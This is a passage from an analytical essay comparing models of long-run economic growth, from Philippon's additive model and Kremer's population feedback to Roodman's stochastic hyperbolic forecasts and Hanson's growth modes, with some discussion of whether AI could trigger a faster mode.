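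Philippon shows that exponential and quadratic curves fit American income per person since 1890 about equally well, so a good fit to past data doesn't show which is right. As a better test, he fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to productivity from 1947 to 1983 and projected both to 2019. The straight line came close to actual productivity, while the exponential forecast was far too high.

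*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) repeats the test with data back to 1890. For each year, the researchers forecast productivity ten years ahead, using only earlier data to estimate the trend. In a simple version of the test, the additive model's average squared error was 0.068, compared with 0.158 for the exponential model. They also gave the additive model an initial 10% chance of being the better one and updated that probability as each forecast came due. It stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then climbed to almost 100%. The additive model also did better in nearly all of the 23 countries studied, although the evidence for China was ambiguous.

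The result is unlikely to be a fluke. Philippon ran 5,000 simulations in which productivity grew exponentially. In only about 2% of them, the additive model won by as much as it does in the American data. In simulations where growth happened to slow down, the figure was about 4%. But Jones and colleagues call additive growth only a "useful approximation" and accept that they could not reject a model with a gentler upward curve.

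The two models imply very different values for an invention. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier, productivity today would be about 10% higher under additive growth but 58% higher under exponential growth, because every later discovery would have built on a higher base. Philippon finds the larger figure implausible. Outside computer manufacturing, he can think of hardly any case in which new inventions keep improving the tools for making more inventions, and he considers such feedback almost impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

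### The breaks in the straight line

Between 1890 and 1933, American productivity rose by 0.017 a year on a scale where its 1890 level is 1. At that rate, productivity would have been zero in 1831. Philippon therefore divides history into periods of additive growth, with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930 when the yearly increment became larger. He links the last two breaks to the spread of major new technologies. The 1930s break came as factories and households adopted electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale.

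| Break | Growth rate just after the break |
|---|---|
| About 1650, Britain | 0.35% a year |
| About 1830, Britain | 0.82% a year |
| About 1930, United States | 3.26% a year |

The main objection is that these breaks account for nearly all of the long-run acceleration, and the additive model does not explain them. With enough breaks, a series of straight lines can follow almost any curve. Philippon concedes part of this point in his combined model, which gives each year a 0.5% to 1% chance of a break and makes the new increment proportional to the level of productivity at the time. Growth is then additive over decades but partly exponential over centuries. Actual growth has been faster than exponential, since each break in the table brought a higher proportional rate than the one before.

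The early breaks also rest on weaker evidence. For Britain before 1914, Philippon estimates productivity from income per person, without data on hours worked, so part of the break around 1650 may reflect people working more hours a year. Between the second and third breaks, the table switches from Britain to the United States, and some of the increase comes from moving to a faster-growing country. With both series set to 1 in 1890, British productivity was rising by 0.0058 a year before the First World War and American productivity by 0.017.

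Additive growth describes the decades since the 1930s well, which is a reason not to expect growth rates to rise by themselves. It is much weaker evidence against another break in the trend. Jones and colleagues note that neither of their models could have predicted the change in the 1930s, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low.

### How large the speed-up was, and how many decades it took

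Growth in total output sped up more than growth in output per person, because population growth sped up too. England had about as many people in the 1630s as in 1300, so before 1700 its total output grew barely faster than its income per person. Great Britain's population rose from roughly 6.5 million in 1700 to 26 million in 1871, or by about 0.8% a year. Adding growth in income per person gives total output growth of about 1.3% a year.

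| Quantity | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, England then Great Britain | About 0.2% (1270–1700) | About 1.3% (1700–1870) | About 6 |
| Output per person, England then Great Britain | 0.20% (1270–1700) | 0.48% (1700–1870) | 2.4 |
| Output per person, England then United States | 0.20% (1270–1700) | About 2% (since 1870) | About 10 |
| Total output, world | 0.35% (about 1560–1760) | 4.7% (about 1960–1975) | About 13 |

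The world figures come from Christiano's doubling times, which rest on DeLong's rough estimates, and the later rate was a peak.

In Britain, productivity began to grow around 1600. The effect of steam peaked about 250 years later, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. World output took about 200 years to go from doubling every 200 years to doubling every 15 years.

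## More people, more ideas: the feedback model of accelerating growth

Farming and industry both raised the growth rate, and a single feedback loop might explain both increases. People have ideas, and ideas raise output. In a Malthusian economy, the extra output supports more people, who have more ideas. If this is right, growth sped up because the population became larger, and each acceleration does not need a separate cause.

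The loop depends on ideas being what economists call non-rival, which means that, unlike most goods, any number of people can use the same idea at once. Many farmers can use the idea of a plough at the same time, even though only one can use a particular plough. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can share what they invent.

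### From ideas to a growth equation

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives the loop in three steps. He first assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and technology improves twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × P

Here A is the level of technology, P is the population, and g is research productivity per person. If every million people raise productivity by 0.001% a year, it grows by 0.005% a year in a world of 5 million people and by 0.5% in a world of 500 million.

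Next, people use this technology to produce output on a fixed amount of land:

output = A × P^β

The exponent β is less than 1 because extra workers have to share the same land. If β is two-thirds, doubling the population without improving technology raises output by 59%, so output per person falls by 21%.

The last step is Malthusian. Whenever income rises above the level at which population is stable, people multiply until it falls back. Population then grows 1/(1 − β) times as fast as technology, which is three times as fast if β is two-thirds. Putting the steps together gives

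growth rate of P = g / (1 − β) × P

In this model, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Total output follows the same rule, because income per person stays the same. English wages after the Black Death suggest that crowding reduces income more than the model assumes, so that 1% better technology supports about 1.4% more people rather than 3%. This changes only the constant that relates population size to its growth rate.

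This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect of 1. The general form is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is population or output and s is a constant. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer shows where other values of B could come from:

B = ψ − (1 − β)(1 − φ)

The exponent ψ is below 1 if inventors in a large population often duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if they help each other. The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps with further inventions. Each invention raises productivity by a fixed percentage if φ is 1, and by a fixed amount if φ is 0. With ψ at 1 and φ at 0, B is still two-thirds. Growth in a Malthusian economy can therefore be hyperbolic even if each invention adds only a fixed amount to productivity, because a growing population produces inventions at an increasing rate.

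### How much time is left

The equation is easiest to solve by following y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. It falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. After t years, then,

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the starting value. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and on that date y is infinite. The wait is y₀^(−B) / (s × B) years. Since s × y₀^B is the current growth rate, this simplifies to

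time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

If B is 1, an economy growing at 0.1% a year has 1,000 years left, and one growing at 1% has 100. The growth rate doubles every time the remaining time halves, so most of the acceleration comes near the end.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois published this equation more than thirty years before Kremer derived it, though they had no economic model. They argued that crowding slows growth in most species because animals compete for food, but that people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, so population growth could speed up as the population rises.

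To test this, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy others. They then chose the curve with the smallest squared errors:

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

This corresponds to a B of about 1.01, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. The curve reached infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, though the margin of error of 5.5 years either way is too wide for the exact day to be serious. The date is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni profile that calls the formula tongue-in-cheek.

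The formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from Deevey's guess of 125,000, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

For three decades after 1960, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1990 it was 5.3 billion, compared with a predicted 5.0 billion, and it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*). But growth was already slower than the formula required. The formula needed 1.9% a year in 1975 and 3% in 1994, whereas population grew by 1.86% a year in the 1970s and more slowly after that. Because population had been above the prediction, it took about twenty years of slower growth to bring it below. A year before the date, the formula predicted 179 billion people, but there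 were about 8.25 billion, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

On 13 November 2026, the world's population was about 8.33 billion and growing by 0.83% a year, according to United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

### How well the model fits past population

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back to one million BC, although the early figures are rough guesses. He compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and the fitted line put growth close to zero at zero population, as the model predicts. He got almost the same result using only data after 200 BC. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight.

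When he estimated the exponent B from the data, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Ending the data in 1960, before population growth slowed, raised the estimate to 1.22. Growth had also accelerated before the industrial era. Between AD 1 and 1600, world population grew by 0.073% a year, about twice as fast as in the previous 10,000 years.

A good fit does not prove that people caused the acceleration, since technology might have sped up by itself, with each discovery making the next one easier. Kremer calculates that φ would then have to be about 4, so that doubling the level of technology would make it improve eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its improvement did not speed up nearly that much. He concedes that φ might have been high in the past and fallen recently, but finds this less plausible.

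Kremer argues that populous countries can stay poor without contradicting the model, because technology spreads and a country's wealth therefore depends more on how well it uses the world's ideas than on how many it produces. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could draw on inventions from at least as many people. He also allows that poor people may have less opportunity to invent. This could weaken the link between population and invention across countries, but not over time in a Malthusian world, because income per person there hardly changes.

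### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions when ideas could not spread between them. Rising seas at the end of the Ice Age flooded the land bridges connecting several regions, which then had almost no contact until about 1500. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced further.

Kremer found that larger regions had more advanced technology in 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their farms, cities and calendars, and then by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania came fourth. Its people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On nearby Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to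 do with size, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four regions with surviving populations falling in this order. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

Kremer also set research productivity at the level that would produce the Old World's population density in 1500, then calculated the densities that the same value implied for other regions.

| Region | Land area (km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
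|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | Not calculated |

The predictions are reasonable for Australia and Tasmania but too low by a factor of more than six for the Americas. The calculation also requires research productivity about six times higher than Kremer's world regression implies. He suggests the starting population may have been larger than he assumed and that sub-Saharan Africa was too isolated to count as part of the Old World.

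The order of the regions is better evidence than the densities, but it cannot show that the number of inventors caused that order. Large landmasses also have more climates and species to domesticate. And with only five regions, one other favourable feature of Eurasia could account for much of the result.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the equation to world output instead of population. He wrote his paper in June 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. Output is arguably the better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, because people can invest it in research and education as well as raising children.

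In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) multiplies McEvedy and Jones's population figures by Maddison's estimates of income. For 10,000 BC he assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each, which gives a world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 output was $73.6 trillion. He avoids DeLong's method of inferring ancient incomes from population growth because it relies on a relationship from the period when countries were leaving the Malthusian economy.

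Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves and treated departures from them as errors. But when growth depends on size, a plague or a late invention affects everything that follows. Roodman therefore adds a random shock at every moment. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a constant rate of loss or gain, such as the wearing out of equipment. The full version uses stochastic calculus, the mathematics that economists use to price financial options. Every run of the model is an alternative history. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, shows twenty runs that all start in 10,000 BC. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BC in one of them, but has still not done so by AD 5000 in others.

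Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy twice as large grows about 46% faster. When he starts the model from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that this explosion never comes is about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make it possible but avoidable.

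The result survives large changes to the ancient data.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient output up to 63% lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient output up to 2.7 times higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| One million BC to 2019, with annual data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| One million BC to 2019, with data every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
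| 10,000 BC to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BC to 2000, with DeLong's figures | 0.52 | 2022 |

Recent data matter more. Adding the 19 years of data after 2000 moved the median date from 2031 to 2047, so it receded almost as fast as time passed. With DeLong's figures, the median date is already in the past.

The formula for the time left shows why. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, it gives

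1 / (0.55 × 0.03) = 61 years

Counting from 2019, that would be 2080. Roodman's date is earlier because his model calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. For infinity to be 28 years away in 2019, the economy should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. This comparison leaves out the shocks and δ, but the gap is large. It has not closed since. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) forecasts growth of 2.5% in 2026, and at that rate infinity would be 73 years away.

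Roodman checked for such failures by fitting the model only to earlier data and calculating how likely each later figure was. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The figures since 1990 are all low relative to the simulations. Neither the Industrial Revolution nor the steady growth of recent decades looks like ordinary random variation around his curve. The model also does poorly over very long periods. When he fits it to data starting in one million BC, it implies a 98% chance that output would never have taken off.

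### What to make of an infinite forecast

Robert Solow, who developed the best-known model of steady growth, joked that saying a quantity will eventually pass any limit is quite different from saying it will do so before Christmas. Roodman replies that growth is steady in Solow's model only because Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the economy.

He illustrates the alternative with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Output is now 6 × 6, or 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation. Growth can accelerate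 in this way even if ideas become harder to find, as long as investment in finding them rises fast enough.

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important at high growth rates, and he suggests three candidates. In the equations, innovations spread instantly, whereas real ones take time to adopt. The share of output invested in each input also follows a fixed rule, although people would change their behaviour if growth were that fast. Finally, the equations leave out limits on energy and natural resources. When he adds a stock of resources that production uses up, output soars and then collapses to almost nothing.

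He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests, and could explode or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, but also allows that technology may have little room left to improve, or that the recent slowdown may be a pause of a century or so. This conclusion is hard to test because almost any future would be consistent with it. The precise forecast of an explosion in 2047 is easier to test, and growth since 2019 has been far too slow to fit it.

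### Why the loop broke

World population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and has more than halved since (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). It fell because people had become richer and were having fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding.

Kremer's full model predicts this. The simple version assumes that population adjusts to better technology at once, but population can only grow so fast. If β is two-thirds and technology improves by 1% a year, population has to grow by 3% a year to keep income per person from rising. World population has never grown that fast. So as technological progress sped up, incomes began to rise, and above a certain level, higher incomes led to smaller families instead of larger ones. Time spent on children costs more when wages are high, and technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer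 children and invest more in each.

Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s, according to Roodman, and 2.3 in the UN's 2024 estimates, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The UN expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Von Foerster and his colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by halving the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

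People still have ideas, and ideas still raise output, but more output no longer leads to more people. Unless something else can take the place of additional people, as AI might, growth has lost the part of the loop that made it accelerate. In Jones's version of the model, where φ is below 1, the long-run growth of technology depends on how fast the population grows:

growth rate of technology = ψ × population growth / (1 − φ)

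With Kremer's illustrative values of 1.2 for ψ and 0.4 for φ, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2%. If population stops growing, technological growth eventually falls to zero.

The American record fits the feedback model poorly. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing fairly steadily. A rising share of people working in research could have made up the difference, but that share cannot rise for ever.

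A shortage of inventors also cannot explain why world output stopped accelerating in the 1970s, because children whom parents decided not to have in 1965 would not have started work until the late 1980s. Slower population growth had a more direct effect on output, which came sooner. Total output grows with the number of people as well as with income per person, so the fall in population growth from 2.1% to 0.83% has by itself taken more than one percentage point off annual output growth.

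### What a factor of 365 would require

Suppose that the loop were working again, with the same B as in the past. Growth would then speed up only as the economy became larger. Because the growth rate rises as y^B, speeding it up by a factor F requires output to grow by a factor of F^(1/B). For a year of progress in a day, with B at 0.55, that is

365^(1/0.55) ≈ 46,000

| B | Output needed for 10 times the growth rate | Output needed for 365 times the growth rate |
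|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 170-fold | 490,000-fold |
| 0.55 | 66-fold | 46,000-fold |
| 0.65 | 35-fold | 8,800-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 365-fold |

In Roodman's data, world output grew 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, and it would have to grow by that factor again before the economy grew 365 times as fast as now. Shared among today's 8.3 billion people, output would then be about $400 million per person a year in 1990 dollars, or about $3 million if B were 1. The equation leaves out limits on energy and resources, which would matter long before output reached the higher figure.

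On the hyperbolic curve, this expansion takes about 60 years from a starting growth rate of 3%. The growth rate doubles in the first 30 years and is ten times its starting level after about 55. It reaches 365 times that level only when two months remain before output becomes infinite. A speed-up of "years into days" therefore falls in the part of the curve where the equation is least believable. Reaching it sooner would require a change in s or B, so that an economy of the present size grew faster.

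## Hanson's sequence of growth modes and the forecast of doubling in weeks

In the feedback model, growth speeds up whenever the economy gets larger. Hanson instead describes the same history as a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. The growth rate jumps by a factor of a hundred or more from one mode to the next. His forecast of a doubling about every two weeks assumes that the next jump will be as large as the earlier ones.

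### Fitting curves to two million years

Hanson took DeLong's series for world output and replaced its figures for before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million over two million years is 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years, which reproduces the pace of the hunting era.

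Hanson first modelled output as a sum of exponential curves. Suppose that one part of an economy produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while another produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. The smaller part catches up after about 150 years, and from then on the whole economy grows at nearly the faster part's rate.

Four such curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. The four had doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson could not find a natural meaning for the 58-year mode, which dominates from 1730 to 1903. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum of the curves switches between them too abruptly to match the Industrial Revolution.

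To allow slower switches, he combined the curves with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is what the old mode would produce alone, y is what the new mode would produce alone, and a sets how far one can replace the other. If a is 1, output is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, output is the larger of the two, so the switch is instant. If a is below 1, the modes produce more together than the sum of x and y. For example, when a is 0.5 and each mode would produce 100 alone, they produce 400 together.

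The economy's growth rate is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode has the weight

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When a is small, this weight rises slowly even if y grows much faster than x.

Three curves combined in this way fitted slightly better than four added together, with an average error of 1.7% and the same number of free parameters.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings so far or in total | Value of a for the switch |
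|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 (of brain size) | Not estimated |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | Not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | Over 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming replaced hunting quickly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms. With these values, the farming mode's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. For industry the same rise takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, so in this model the Industrial Revolution is only half finished.

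In a reply to an earlier draft, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) questioned whether the world's farms could still produce more than its industry. Hanson answers in the May text that the labels are not literal, and that much of today's non-farm economy belongs to the old mode. He looked for activities that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and the number of American engineers doubled every 10 years. He tentatively suggests that the new mode consists of specialists sharing knowledge through networks.

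### From three ratios to two weeks

The forecast takes the ratio between each doubling time and the next, and divides 6.3 years by it.

| Step | Ratio of doubling times | Next doubling time, if the ratio repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | About 150 | 15 days |
| Hunting to farming | About 250 | 9 days |
| Farming to industry | About 140 | 16 days |

Hanson's forecast is that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Growth would be 340 to 600 times faster, so what is now a year of growth would take 15 to 26 hours.

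A factor of 2.4 in that speed-up comes from assuming that industry will first finish its own transition, from a doubling time of 15 years to one of 6.3. Hanson later compared actual doubling times. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he calculates that farming sped growth up by a factor of 250, and that industry sped it up by a factor of 60, from a doubling every 900 years to one every 15. He concludes that the economy would next double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Based on actual doubling times, a year of growth would take between a day and a half and six days.

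The CES formula also gives the length of the transition. If the next mode doubles every 16 days and combines with industry as industry did with farming, its weight will rise from 10% to 90% in about three years. In an example from a 2004 essay by Hanson, which Finney (2004) reposted as *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, growth is 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

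In the formula, a faster new mode always takes over sooner, so this is not separate evidence that the change would be sudden. With the same value of a, a mode that doubled once a year would need about 80 years to take over.

Hanson's wording became more cautious between versions. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see a very dramatic change" within a century, but a later version, quoted on Cold Takes, has "could see". In the abstract of his December version, he added that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode. The doubling time changed from "weeks, not years" in May to "days, not years" in December, though the two phrases describe much the same figure. Hanson also complained that IEEE Spectrum had made the opening of his 2008 article too bold by printing "I expect" where he had written that such a change "may" follow.

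### Animal brains as a growth mode

The Cambrian explosion enters the model only as the starting date for growth in the largest animal brain. To estimate that growth, Hanson combined two published trends. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body volume to the power of two-thirds doubled about every 50 million. Adding up the doublings per million years gives

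1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) = 0.0295

or one doubling every 34 million years.

Hanson includes brains because an economy like ours could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. But the ratio of 150 between brains and hunting compares two different quantities, the size of an organ and the number of people. The brain measure also tracks only the largest brains. In the 2004 essay, Hanson notes that the typical animal stayed about the same size while the range of sizes widened. A widening range raises the maximum even if most lineages don't grow.

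Hanson's calculation leaves out the fourfold to tenfold speed-up of evolution in the Cambrian because his model has no earlier mode to compare with brains. In 2004 he tried adding the expansion of the universe as an earlier mode. The distance between galaxies doubles every ten billion years, about 300 times more slowly than brains grew. In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he instead used the length of genomes, which doubled about every half a billion years, so the step from genomes to brains is a factor of only about 17. He dates the start of the genome mode to ten billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth.

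Leaving brains out reduces the sample to two ratios but does not change the forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, because those two ratios set both ends of the range.

### How much the forecast depends on the fit

Hanson gives no margin of error for any of the doubling times. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman pointed out that Hanson's paper, like most work on the subject, does not systematically address how to measure the quality of a fit. The close agreement between the three ratios is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain each one is.

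The industrial doubling time matters most, because it enters the calculation twice, as the starting point and as part of the last ratio:

next doubling time = (industrial doubling time)² / farming doubling time

With 6.3 years, this gives 16 days. With 15 years it gives three months.

The plain sum of exponentials fits almost as well as the CES model but gives a much vaguer forecast. Its four ratios imply that the next doubling time will be about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, which is 4 to 300 times faster than a doubling every 15 years. The two slowest figures come from the 58-year mode, so anyone who shares Hanson's doubts about that mode can discount them. Before the full paper, Hanson (1998) gave a similarly wide range in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from one month to four years.

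The forecast also depends on the prehistoric data. Finney's reply quotes the fitted table from March 2000, when Hanson was still using older population figures. In that table, the hunting economy doubled every 130,000 years and followed an earlier mode that doubled every 1.37 million years, a step of only about tenfold. A tenfold step from industry would give a next doubling time of about seven months. By May, Hanson had replaced the older figures, and the earlier mode no longer appeared. The new population estimates may well be better, but they include only two points before 10,000 BC. They also make the hunting rate an average over two million years, while the industrial rate covers about a century, so the interval effect makes the two hard to compare.

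Other writers have drawn a much milder forecast from the same three eras. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) puts annual growth below 0.01% for Stone Age foragers, below 1% for farming societies and between 1% and 10% for industrial ones. It infers that the next era will bring double-digit growth, with the economy doubling in years.

### Choosing the episodes afterwards

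Hanson chose his modes in hindsight, and his list leaves out much that others would include. For example, it omits complex cells, language, cities and printing, which all changed what living things or people could do. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, a post from a debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that one could find many more than four such shifts, such as multicellular life.

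Hanson replies that he selects by growth rate, not importance. In the 2004 essay he argues that most great inventions, including writing, cities, printing presses and electricity, help keep a mode going without changing its pace. His post *The Growth Groove Game* applies the rule to writing, which appeared well after farming began and so can't have started it. Anyone who credits writing with the Industrial Revolution has to explain why it did so little for growth in the thousands of years before 1800.

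This is a good answer for cities and printing, since a hundredfold jump would show up in world output over the past few thousand years. Hanson's paper does mention, however, that some economists have modelled the rise of cities as a transition between exponential growth paths. There is no such test for complex cells. Hanson concedes that too little is known about life before animals to identify its growth rates, so cells are absent from the sequence for lack of data.

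Language and art are harder cases. Many archaeologists once believed that modern human behaviour appeared suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which could have been another change of growth mode. In *Growth Mode Jump Example*, Hanson discusses a proposal that complex skills could last only once people lived densely enough to copy one another. He accepts that this let technology improve faster. He finds no clear sign that population grew faster before farming, but there are so few population estimates for the period that such a sign would be easy to miss.

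In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson writes that his model predicts a smooth acceleration in growth, starting around 100,000 years ago and nearly reaching full farming speed about 5,000 years ago. He cites new finds that make the supposed revolutions look gradual, including stone spear points 200,000 years older than expected and a settlement in Jordan from 20,000 years ago. However, the prediction assumes that the switch to farming was as smooth as the switch to industry. His own paper had fitted a much sharper transition to farming (*a* = 2.4) than to industry (*a* = 0.094). The finds support a gradual change in behaviour, but they count against the sharp farming transition in that fit.

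Selecting by growth rate also means that a small jump will usually disappear into a mode or into the transition between two modes, as the 58-year mode did when Hanson changed the formula. The jumps that remain are bound to be large, so the list cannot show how often growth speeds up by a factor of two or three.

### Testing the model against later growth

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data that ended in 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. World output grew 37-fold over that period. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the CES model, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold. The CES model was wrong mainly about timing, because it put the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concludes that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

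Growth since 2000 has been slower than Hanson's fitted values predict. Under those values, growth should have risen from about 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.9% in 2026, and the economy would eventually double every 6.3 years. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* cites World Bank data showing average growth of 2.65% a year between 2015 and 2022. The United Nations forecasts 2.5% for 2026, a rate at which the economy doubles every 28 years. Finney doubted the 6.3-year figure from the start and thought 15 years more reasonable.

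If the industrial economy's long-run doubling time turned out to be 28 years, growth would have sped up by a factor of about 32 between farming and industry, and another speedup of that size would give a doubling time of about ten months. Hanson could reply that a few slow decades mean little in a transition lasting four centuries, and his paper does report fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years. But if recent decades mean that little, they can't support the 6.3-year figure either.

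Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would arrive by assuming that each mode might last for about as many doublings of output as an earlier one. By 2000, output had already doubled more times under industry than under either hunting or farming, so this assumption put the next mode in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he wrote. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gave 2072, and his other ways of counting gave 1963 and several dates between 2032 and 2162.

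In 2008 Hanson wrote that the next transition seemed either "already overdue" or due around 2075. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people who hear it will die before anyone can check it.

### What would drive the next mode

Hanson thinks a new mode becomes possible once the old one reaches a certain scale. Farming may have needed enough hunters, and industry enough farmers. In the 2004 essay, he considered what could cause another jump and set aside space colonies and new energy sources because land and energy account for only a small share of spending. Wages make up about 70% of world income, so machines that could do almost every job would have a huge effect, and economic growth would no longer have to depend on population growth.

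At the time he expected such machines to come from scanning human brains and simulating them in computers, because AI software was progressing so slowly that it might take centuries to produce them. His economic argument applies equally to any machine that can do nearly all human work. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* generalises the argument. Factories can double their equipment in weeks or months, but equipment is little use without workers, who take much longer to produce. If factories could also make substitutes for workers, the economy might double every month or so.

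Hanson does not think an intelligence explosion, in which smarter machines design still smarter ones, will cause the acceleration. He argues that people can imagine thousands of feedback loops, but only about five have ever produced a large jump in growth. He also argues that machines as capable as people would set off the factory effect before an intelligence explosion.

Hanson's earlier work gives reasons to expect a slower change. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that a single technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth, because production needs many inputs and the slowest to improve holds back the rest. From historical trends in saving and investment, he inferred that the economy might reach a fast mode in about a century and a half. When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile that argument with a jump caused by brain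 simulations or some other computer technology. The essay's emphasis on labour partly answers this question, because nearly every kind of production uses labour.

The result also depends on which trend one extends. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu observe that extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated would put full automation centuries away. They say Hanson likes this kind of exercise, but they reject the conclusion.

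Hanson has also modelled machine intelligence directly, without using the historical ratios. A commenter on *Testing My Growth Model* quotes one result in which annual growth rises about tenfold, from 4.3% to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months. Hanson says that simple growth models can also produce a doubling time of a month, a week or less, depending on their assumptions about the machines.

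## Steady acceleration, separate jumps or one break: which description fits the record

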